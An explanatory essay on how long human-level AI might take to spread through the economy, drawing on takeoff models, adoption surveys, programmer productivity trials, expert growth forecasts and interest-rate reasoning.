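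Higher adjustment costs delay both the AI's abilities and its use, because they slow the building of the computing power needed to train and run it. Davidson's loop has a similar consequence if customers' slow adoption leaves less money for the next model.

But adjustment costs of this kind describe the difficulty of building quickly. An accounting practice could have the computing power it needs and still spend two years deciding who will sign the tax returns, and cheaper construction wouldn't shorten that delay. GATE is therefore more useful for questions about chips and factories than for questions about partners, customers and licensing boards.

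### Why AI companies would use it first

An AI company can use its own AI without waiting for other firms. Davidson expected deployment in AI research to follow capability closely, with more than 20% of AI research automated by the time AI could readily do 20% of tasks in the wider economy. Patel reported that in August 2026 Claude already led more than a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work.

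AI companies skip procurement, much of their work is already in code, and their researchers know the tasks they are handing over to AI. A failed experiment usually wastes computing time and harms nobody, and no licensing board has to approve a new training method.

AI companies also have a financial reason to keep their best AI for internal use when computing power is scarce. Suppose a company can run 100,000 human-level AI workers. Hiring them out around the clock at $10 an hour each would bring in about $8.8 billion a year. If a year of their research would instead bring forward the next model by six months, and that model would earn $50 billion a year, the research would be worth about $25 billion, so the company would earn more by making its customers wait.

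Davidson thought that this could lead to a very abrupt impact takeoff. Companies have an incentive to keep investing in research as long as research by AI keeps producing better AI. Once the returns from this research fall, perhaps after the companies have superhuman AI, they have a strong incentive to sell it, and would start deploying a system far better than any the public had seen.

Companies also need money in the meantime, so they would probably sell some AI for the easiest and most profitable uses. A competitor could specialise in selling to customers while the leader concentrated on research. Davidson therefore gave only about a 15% chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before some AI could disempower humanity. The $3 trillion corresponds to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks and excludes AI's work in AI research.

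If an AI company uses a human-level AI only internally for the first year, the lag is a year longer, counted from the day the AI exists. But customers then get a more capable system that takes less work to integrate, which could shorten the rest of the lag.

### *AI 2027* and its special economic zones

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, presents this as a story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its best systems mainly for its own research and sells weaker versions to the public. Its AIs take over coding, then the rest of AI research, and produce superintelligence by the end of 2027. Some people lose their jobs before then, but most of the economy has little time to reorganise.

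In the scenario, AI then transforms the physical economy through special economic zones, where the American and Chinese governments let AIs direct the construction of factories and robots without the usual permits. Each government allows this because it fears falling behind the other. The zones bypass slow institutions, much as manufacturers in the 1920s bypassed old factories by building new ones, so nobody has to persuade every existing firm to change.

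The zones directly address one cause of delay, regulation, because a national government can suspend many of its own rules. They would not provide medical or accounting services to people living under ordinary law elsewhere. Robots would also still need gears, motors and electricity, although the paper predicts that superintelligence will find ways to produce these much faster. The zones are therefore a plausible route to rapid industrial growth, but a less obvious route to rapid change in schools or courts.

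If other firms adopted AI more slowly, the dates in the first part of the scenario would hardly change unless lower sales left OpenBrain with less money for chips, because the main feedback loop is inside OpenBrain. The second part depends far more on the speed of deployment. If governments refused to create the zones, superintelligence could exist for years while most factories stayed as they were, unless it found another way to get new factories built.

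In December 2025, the authors released a new model with later dates than the original scenario. It focuses on the automation of AI research, so it can give a date for superintelligence without giving one for the effect on GDP. A change in the date for superintelligence need not shift the date of the GDP effect by the same amount.

### Two blocs in RAND's model

Slow deployment also matters when countries compete. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models a leading bloc and a following one, and separately tracks how far the follower lags in AI quality, AI adoption, and computing hardware. The model assumes that AI can replace any worker and works reliably.

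Each gap affects the others. Wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and better AI encourages wider use. Copying and catch-up shrink both gaps. If hardware isn't scarce and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, the leader pulls away when

*β* · *ρ* > *c* · *d*

where *β* is how strongly use improves the AI, *ρ* is how strongly better AI increases its use, and *c* and *d* are the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would otherwise close. Suppose each gap would close at 20% a year, so that *c* · *d* = 0.04. With *β* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.3, the left side is 0.06 and the leader's advantage grows without limit. If slow firms and cautious regulators in the leading bloc halve *ρ* to 0.15, the left side falls to 0.03 and the follower catches up. Slower deployment has then changed the outcome as well as its date.

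The outcome is different if better AI directly speeds up AI research. The leader's technology can then pull ahead even if the rest of its economy makes little use of it. Sytsma tested this by simulating limits on the leader's deployment, such as trade standards and procurement bans in other countries, starting once the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. The table shows how often these limits prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years in simulations that would otherwise have reached one, and how often a broader policy that also restricted the leader's hardware and research did so.

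| Policy against the leader | AI speeds up its own improvement | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on deployment, weak to strong | 0.3% to 0.8% | 10% to 19% |
| Limits on deployment, hardware and research, weak to strong | 3% to 12% | 30% to 93% |

Slow investment had a milder effect. When the leader began with a 12-month head start, 57% of simulations reached a hundredfold gap if capital adjusted quickly, compared with 46% if it adjusted slowly. About a fifth ended in convergence either way. Slow investment mostly gave the follower more time but didn't remove the cause of the divergence.

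These percentages are not probabilities that the event will happen, because Sytsma drew the uncertain inputs evenly from wide ranges, some of them openly speculative. Of the hundredfold gaps, 96% came from simulations in which AI sped up its own improvement. The rate at which a follower catches up in deployment is based partly on smartphones, which went from 10% to 50% adoption in four years. People could buy a smartphone without reorganising their workplace, so a follower might take longer to catch up in using AI than that comparison implies.

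## What does the spread of today's AI show?

By mid-2026 nearly half of American workers used AI in their jobs, but only for a small part of the working week, and economists found little sign of it in national productivity. AI still falls short of human level at most jobs, but these figures are the most direct evidence of how quickly firms and workers take up a technology that improves every few months. In software and a few other fields, AI is already good enough to allow a partial test of how long people take to adopt it once it can do the work.

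### Why surveys of AI use disagree

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI in any part of their work. From December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17% and 20% said they had, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter. By early August, the share ranged from about a fifth among the smallest firms to more than a third among the largest, according to Poleg's dashboard of the Census data.

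Workers report much higher use. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) draws on a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. The share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026, according to Equitable Growth's summary of the paper (2026). A third survey, of senior executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, put the share of the labour force working at firms that use AI at 78% in November 2025.

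In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between surveys to what each one counts. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ 27% of workers. Those with at least 250 employees are less than 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI.

Suppose an economy consists of nine accounting practices with 10 employees each and one bank with 210. Only the bank uses AI, and 84 of its employees use it. Surveys could correctly put AI adoption at 10% by counting firms, 70% by weighting firms by employment, or 28% by counting workers.

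*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that weighting firms by employment raises the Census figure for November 2025 to January 2026 from 18% to 32%. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the question is worded and who answers it. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". When it broadened the question, reported use in manufacturing more than doubled.

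The choice of sample can matter even more. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its small-business training programme, and 86% used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). That is about four times the Census figure for the smallest firms. Owners who seek out training are probably keener than most to try new methods.

It is also easy to read too much into small changes from one survey to the next. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that the employment-weighted Census figure had fallen to 11% under the old question, and that other surveys suggested business adoption was stalling. But the worker survey showed faster growth that same month, and use at work rose another four percentage points over the next six months.

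### Many users, few hours

The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of how much work it does. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which reports the latest wave of the same worker survey. But AI assisted only 6.3% of all working hours, up from 4.1% in 2024. Workers estimated that it saved 2.2% of all hours, up from 1.6%.

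If workers put all the saved time into equally useful work, output per hour would be about 2.2% higher than without AI. The saving grew by 0.6 percentage points in a little under two years, which would have added roughly a third of a point a year to productivity growth. Ordinary year-to-year changes in productivity could easily hide an effect that small.

Workers also don't put all the time AI saves them back into work. In a US Chamber of Commerce Foundation survey of small-business workers, 59% of AI users did more or better work with the time they saved, but 28% used some of it to avoid extra hours and 23% took breaks or dealt with personal matters, according to MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*. Only 6% used AI to automate a series of tasks with little human involvement.

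Bick and colleagues also asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupations they did, and which they used AI for. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks had AI use above 50% among the workers who did them, and no task had AI use above 70%.

Senior executives also use AI only lightly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. AI was in use at 69% of their firms, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. That average covers only the executives, not the whole workforce. About 28% of the executives didn't use AI at all, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026).

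Records of actual use show much faster growth. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied firms that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations. The number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it produced for them rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had already adopted it by June 2025, output rose about fourfold, so roughly half of the total growth came from them.

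Several of these researchers work for OpenAI, and its customers are not typical. Among American public companies, the median adopter had about eleven times the revenue of the median non-adopter. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of work, because a longer answer isn't necessarily more useful. But the study shows that a firm can count as an adopter for years before most of the growth in its use happens.

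### Jobs and productivity so far

In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, about nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. But 60% expected no effect on productivity, so a minority of firms accounts for most of the expected gain.

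The three years they looked back on were mostly 2023 to 2025, when AI was much weaker than it is now. A March 2026 Atlanta Fed working paper was somewhat more positive. According to TechInformed, it found labour productivity gains that varied by industry, and few job losses overall.

National data show a similar pattern. In a Federal Reserve paper mostly finished in June 2026, Carollo and colleagues found that AI had small and somewhat mixed effects on the labour market. They found some evidence that it had affected people early in their careers and a few narrow occupations. American productivity growth had risen in recent years, but mostly before generative AI spread, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

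AI can have a small effect on total employment while greatly changing particular jobs. If AI halved the number of people needed in occupations that employ 1% of workers, and half of those displaced found other work, total employment would fall by 0.25%.

### Does AI make programmers faster?

In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The trial is the best-known evidence that AI can fail to help even where people expect it to. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

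The evidence for a slowdown was always fairly weak. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the data in October with a method designed for small samples, and the estimated range for the effect just included zero. The paper also shows that AI users spent 24% more hours in total. The two results differ because a few very long tasks affect total hours more than the time for a typical task.

METR (2026) began a new trial in August 2025 with better tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero change, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

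Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the second trial hard to interpret. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks where AI saved the most time, and METR thinks the true speed-up was larger.

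One way around this problem is to give everyone AI and vary which model they get. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI, and it tested only one task, with a result that is easy to measure.

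Trials in ordinary companies had found gains even with simpler tools. Across three experiments with 4,867 programmers, access to an assistant that suggests code raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, according to Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026). Less experienced programmers used the assistant more and gained more. METR's first trial, by contrast, tested experts on code they already knew, where an assistant is less helpful.

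AI can also speed up work by more than it raises the work's value. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an attractive display of some data in an hour. Without AI, the display would have taken a week, and the researcher would not have made it. The survey figures are people's own estimates, and such estimates were badly wrong in METR's first trial.

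### When faster work waits for someone else

Bottlenecks also occur within firms. If AI lets accountants prepare tax returns twice as fast, but one partner still checks the same number a day, unchecked returns pile up and clients receive no more than before. The firm gains only if someone helps with the checking or the accountants use the time saved for other work clients want.

Software companies have the same problem. Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared three generations of AI tools in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). Tools that complete lines increased the amount of code submitted for review by about 40%, and conversational assistants brought the increase to 140%, according to Quartz (2026). Autonomous agents increased the number of saved changes by 180%, far more than the 30% rise in releases that Narayanan and Kapoor cite from the same study.

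Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI and human effort. If AI did half the work of producing software and became infinitely good at it, output could rise by only 26% unless people did more of the other half. If programmers moved all the time they saved into that half, output could reach about two and a half times its original level.

Having more software isn't necessarily useful either. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no rise in total use. People have only so many hours to spend on apps, so a new app may take users from another.

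Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found a similar pattern in records from more than 700 companies that develop software. Companies produced 30% more lines of code after introducing AI agents, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, but the number of planned tasks and features they completed did not clearly change. The time from proposing a change to accepting it rose by 49%, and reviewers asked for corrections almost twice as often.

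A company can do better if it changes how it reviews code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, from 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer made 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

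That doubling took ten months. A developer's output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, and most of the gain came as they used it more. Other things changed at the company too, so in their main estimate He and colleagues attribute a 46% increase to AI. The gain was much larger in code begun since 2022 than in older code, where AI had no clear effect. Old code seems to have limited the gains from AI, much as old factories slowed electrification.

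The company's reviewers couldn't keep up with the new code as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, which suggests that quality held up, although faults that appear years later would not yet show in the data.

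This company was unusually favourable to AI and gave its staff unlimited access to the tools, so its experience shows what a willing firm could do within a year with an AI that still couldn't replace its programmers.

### Slow diffusion, or AI that isn't good enough?

Weak effects could mean that firms are slow to use what AI can do, or that AI can't yet do enough. Patel prefers the second explanation for AI's low revenue. Each fits part of the evidence.

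The best sign of slow diffusion is that some workers use AI for a task while others doing the same task don't. If 40% of the people who prepare research reports use AI for them, its limits cannot fully explain why the other 60% don't, since both groups can buy the same models. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. This suggests that learning to use AI takes time, though people with the most to gain may have started earliest.

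Rules about sensitive information seem to matter too. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, compared with the 61% that researchers would predict from the tasks in their jobs. Many of those tasks are clerical work that AI can do, but the records are private and mistakes can be serious.

The ChatGPT Enterprise data offer some support for the other explanation. If firms were just learning to use a fixed technology, each firm's use should speed up a certain time after it adopted the technology. Instead, Chatterji and colleagues found that use accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of customers, whenever they had joined. A common cause, such as better models, fits this pattern well, though a price cut or a sales campaign might also produce it.

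The effect of better models is very hard to separate from that of growing experience, because both increase with time. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI's share of pull requests rose fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. But when they tested a made-up release in August 2025, it appeared to raise output as much as the real releases did, because the company was adopting AI so quickly that almost any date would have looked important.

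Comparing AI's test results with its use doesn't settle the matter either. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could do more than people used it for in nine occupations. But it compared the test results of a 2026 model with people's conversations with older models, some as old as GPT-3.5. The tested model also made only about 60% of the required calls to other software correctly. An office might reasonably decide not to give such a system a whole job, even if the system usually followed the right general steps.

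### Software, mathematics and call centres

Fields where AI is already very capable offer a fairer test. Software is the clearest case, and the differences between companies are very large.

| Where | What AI's share refers to | AI's share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code contributions | Over 90% | September 2026 |
| Company studied by He and colleagues | Pull requests | About 90% | April 2026 |
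| Google | New code | 75% | 2026 |
| More than 700 companies | Pull requests made by AI agents | 10.8% | March 2026 |
| Public code on GitHub | Saved changes made by Claude Code alone | About 4% | Early 2026 |

The Anthropic figure comes from its October 2026 securities filing, and the Google figure from its chief executive, as *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports. These measures are not fully comparable. For example, the 10.8% would leave out a pull request that AI mostly wrote but a person submitted. Still, 95% of the companies in that sample had introduced AI agents, so most of the difference is probably in how much companies use them.

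At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI's share of the code reached 90% about five months after the release of Opus 4.5, although the company's use of AI was already growing. Google's share went from just over a quarter in late 2024 to three quarters in 2026. If the average company's share doubled every six months from March 2026, it would reach 86% in September 2027, nearly two years after Opus 4.5. That growth rate is a guess. These figures suggest that AI takes less than six months to take over most coding at eager companies and perhaps two years at ordinary ones. A large increase in useful software is taking longer and hasn't happened yet.

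In mathematics, AI began solving problems almost as soon as it was able to. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Mathematicians did not have to change how they worked, because OpenAI could produce the results itself and anyone could check them.

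The effect on mathematicians' jobs will take longer. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, almost all of them before OpenAI's release. About 70% thought their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. But universities typically hire once a year and employ many mathematicians to teach, so it could be years before the number of jobs reflects what AI can do.

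Call centres are the best of the three for judging the effect on employment. Revelio Labs, which collects data on workforces, reported in October 2026 that the number of call-centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number had grown for more than a decade before the peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

Employment started to fall about a year after ChatGPT's release, but has since fallen by less than 2% a year. At that rate, it would take 36 years to halve. AI may have reduced employment by more than this, since employment would probably have kept growing without it. The decline could accelerate as AI improves, but it could also have other causes. In the Philippines, contact centres and similar businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association.

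But AI may not have been able to do the whole job for most of this period. A chatbot may answer routine questions well but fail when an angry customer has an unusual problem with a bill. So the slow decline is weaker evidence of slow diffusion than it looks.

AI can also spread more easily in all three fields than in most others. Programmers work on computers, can test code automatically and rarely need a licence. Mathematicians have no customers to persuade, and a computer can often check their proofs. Call centres already record their conversations, and many companies buy the service from a contractor they can replace. An accounting practice, by contrast, has private data and legal liability, and its clients learn of mistakes only when the tax authority finds them. Driverless cars, whose mistakes can kill, spread far more slowly.

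### When AI can help with its own adoption

According to the surveys, people must learn to use today's AI, connect it to their records and check its work. In the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation's survey, 41% of small-business workers said it was unclear how AI applied to their business, and 41% mentioned a lack of skills. A human-level AI could study the business, suggest what to do and then do it. But 47% were worried about privacy or security, and they wouldn't necessarily be more willing to give their customers' records to a more capable AI.

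AI shows early signs of clearing obstacles to its own use. The company that He and colleagues studied had more AI-written code than people could review, so it had AI review most of it. This happened within a year, but people decided to make the change, and they already knew how software review worked.

AI also seems to be speeding up work on better AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI. METR estimated that progress had doubled, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the tests, and Anthropic withheld much of the most informative evidence from publication. Faster research at Anthropic also does not show that AI can reorganise the businesses of Anthropic's customers.

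Researchers could detect that by comparing how long successive groups of firms take to reach the same level of use. If AI were increasingly able to help with its own deployment, a firm that started in 2027 should reach that level faster than a similar firm that started in 2024. Chatterji and colleagues already record each customer's starting date. They would have to compare firms of the same size, because large companies adopted first and later customers may be small practices with no staff to spare for deployment.

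## How large a gap do forecasters expect?

Forecasters have worked much harder on when human-level AI will arrive than on how long the economy would take to follow. Sarma and colleagues found that most forecasting methods predict AI capability, and few predict deployment or wider economic change. Anyone who wants the expected gap has to infer it, either by subtracting one forecast date from another or by using surveys that ask people to suppose a certain level of AI and then predict GDP. Subtraction gives 69 years, but that figure doesn't measure how long AI would take to spread through the economy.

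### Sixty-nine years between two questions

In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked 1,714 respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

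The questionnaire's instructions to both groups were to "think feasibility, not adoption", so both dates are forecasts of what machines will be able to do, whether or not employers buy them. The seven decades between 2047 and the later date are therefore not a forecast of how long firms will take to adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues come close to reading the gap that way in their summary, where they write that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. In a later chapter, however, they treat the gap as an effect of how the questions were framed.

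The two dates are hard to reconcile if both are forecasts of what machines can do, because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could do nearly every occupation. The gap also varies widely between surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, in which researchers put full automation of labour 122 years away, about 77 years after machines could do every task. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and 69 in 2023. If this were the time researchers expected adoption to take, they would have cut their estimate by 35 years in a single year, when they had learned a lot about ChatGPT but little about how firms reorganise. The gap is only ten years if we compare the dates by which the forecasts gave a 10% chance, 2027 and 2037.

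Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. One possibility is that the people asked about occupations were already thinking about ones that are hard to automate. They first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced especially fast. People may also have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. Some may have considered adoption despite being told not to, in which case part of the gap would be a diffusion lag, but nobody can tell how much.

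The wording of a question can by itself move such dates by many years. When Grace and colleagues asked for the chance that machines could do every task by certain years, the answers implied even odds in 34 years, but this fell to 17 years when they asked when the chance would reach certain levels. The survey is also out of date. Its respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, but AI was doing so by 2026.

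### Supposing that AI succeeds by 2030

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used a method better suited to finding the gap. The researchers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what would happen to the US economy in each scenario. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public.

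In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days and outperforms all paralegals, clerical workers and freelance programmers, while robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. This scenario is close to human-level AI with physical work included. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay its use. The growth forecasts therefore include whatever delay each respondent expected.

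On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth, with the typical 10th and 90th percentile forecasts in brackets.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall forecast | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall forecast | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
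| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

According to the economists' figures, rapid AI progress would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect. That difference equals six or seven years of growth at 3.5% a year. By then, machines would have been better than people at most work for two decades.

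The respondents who expected the most growth tended to predict scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh an ageing population or political trouble, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study. Some doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure.

### A long delay or a small effect?

Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by slow and uneven diffusion, citing electrification, cars and personal computers. But if delay were the main reason, growth should start low and then rise sharply, as productivity growth in American factories did in the 1920s. The economists' median rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%. They either expect the lag to last well beyond twenty years or think even fully adopted AI would add little to growth. Many of their other reasons, such as shortages of energy and chips,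 an ageing population and trade wars, fit the second view. The AI experts' rise from 3.7% to 5.3% looks more like a delay.

If Cunningham's assumed twenty-year half-life for adoption applied from 2030, growth would be as low as 3.5% in the late 2040s only if potential output were growing by about 6% a year. Slow adoption alone therefore can't explain the economists' forecast. The economists must also expect AI to raise potential output far more slowly than Cunningham does.

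Cunningham objects that the answers hardly fit the scenario. In the forecasts, rapid progress adds only about 1.5 percentage points to growth compared with slow progress, even though AI would have another twenty years to improve after 2030. Some defend the modest medians by saying that such powerful AI could shrink GDP as easily as expand it. Cunningham replies that forecasters who believed this should have given a wider range with a lower bottom. For 2025–2029, the economists' typical range was 1.0% to 4.0% overall and 1.2% to 5.5% with rapid AI, so it widened only at the top.

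Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stuck too closely to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. Respondents may also have imagined a different scenario from the one described. Those who did usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Economists who assumed far fewer robots would have good reason to expect less growth.

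The forecasts for jobs look more like a delayed effect. Economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to be 2.2 percentage points lower in 2030 with rapid AI than with slow AI, and 4.2 points lower in 2050, when the difference is roughly 10 million people.

### How much work would involve AI?

Karger and colleagues also asked what share of working hours generative AI would assist. Economists' overall forecast was 10.1% in 2030, up from an estimated 3.35% in 2024. In the quarterly survey of American workers, the share had already reached 6.3% by mid-2026. At its recent pace it would reach about 11% in 2030, so the economists were in effect predicting that the present trend would continue.

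With rapid AI, they expected 24.2% of hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. If the share rose steadily between those years, it would reach half of all hours in about 2044, roughly fourteen years after AI surpasses people at most tasks. This is the study's closest equivalent to a forecast of the diffusion lag, though it measures intensive use rather than output. Superforecasters expected only 33% in 2050.

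The measure counts only hours that people work, which is a serious flaw for this purpose. Suppose four of an accounting practice's ten employees use AI all day, so that AI assists 40% of the practice's hours. If AI then replaces those four and the other six still don't use it, the figure falls to zero, even though AI is doing more of the work. A low forecast could therefore mean that firms will hardly use AI, or that AI will work without people.

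The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts repeatedly. In February 2026, its members gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' respondents had, but made similar economic forecasts. In effect, they predicted a wider gap.

### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

In 2025, Cunningham argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how good AI will become, and much less about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance in economists' forecasts of 2030 GDP growth, and concluded that the economists disagree mostly about how the economy would respond to AI. About 79% of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario for AI progress, 16% from disagreement between economists about growth in the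 same scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen.

This result depends partly on how little the economists expected AI to affect growth. If they all expect a small effect, disagreeing about the chance of rapid AI can't make their growth forecasts differ much. Suppose one economist gives rapid AI a 5% chance and another gives it 25%. Their overall forecasts differ by 0.2 percentage points if both think rapid AI would add one point to growth, and by 4 points if both think it would add 20. The study also may not have included many people with the most extreme expectations, and Cunningham's claim was largely about how those people differ from everyone else.

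### Forecasts from late 2026

By September 2026, some economists accepted that AI was advancing extremely fast but still predicted slow growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think that the explosion in capabilities is already happening and will continue. They still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a reasonable baseline. They therefore expect a lag of at least a decade, counted from 2026, before double-digit growth, if it ever comes.

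Their baseline would still be a large change. After fifteen years of growth at 4.5%, the economy would be 44% larger than after fifteen years at 2%. But that baseline is far below what some people at AI companies expect. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei's suggestion of growth of 10% to 15% a year, and advice from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, to prepare for the economy to double in a single year during the 2030s.

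Forecasts of capability differ widely too. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives it around 20%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself rapidly with a fixed supply of chips. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

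Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil doubts that the explosion will happen by 2029, so most of the eleven years between those dates may be time in which AI is still learning to do the work, rather than diffusion lag. Some of that work is physical. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed, which is still a long way from replacing a roofer.

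### What interest rates could reveal

People can answer a survey carelessly, but investors lose money if they are wrong. Long-term interest rates, after subtracting expected inflation, depend partly on how much growth investors expect. People who think they will soon be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Firms that expect a boom also want to borrow so that they can build. Both push interest rates up. In the simplest textbook version, the real interest rate is

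*r* = *δ* + *θ* · *g*

where *δ* is how impatient people are, *θ* is how quickly extra income loses its value to them as they get richer, and *g* is the expected growth of their spending. If *δ* is 1% and *θ* is 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%.

The rate on a thirty-year bond is roughly the average of the short-term rates investors expect over those thirty years. Suppose growth is 2% until human-level AI has spread through the economy, and 10% afterwards.

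| Human-level AI arrives | Diffusion lag | Growth speeds up | Thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | None | In 5 years | 9.7% |
| In 5 years | 15 years | In 20 years | 5.7% |
| In 20 years | None | In 20 years | 5.7% |
| In 20 years | 15 years | In 35 years | 3.0% |

A very high interest rate would suggest that investors expect both early AI and fast diffusion. But a rate of 5.7% is equally consistent with early AI that spreads slowly and late AI that spreads immediately. Comparing ten-year and thirty-year bonds could help show when investors expect growth to speed up, but not when they expect human-level AI to arrive.

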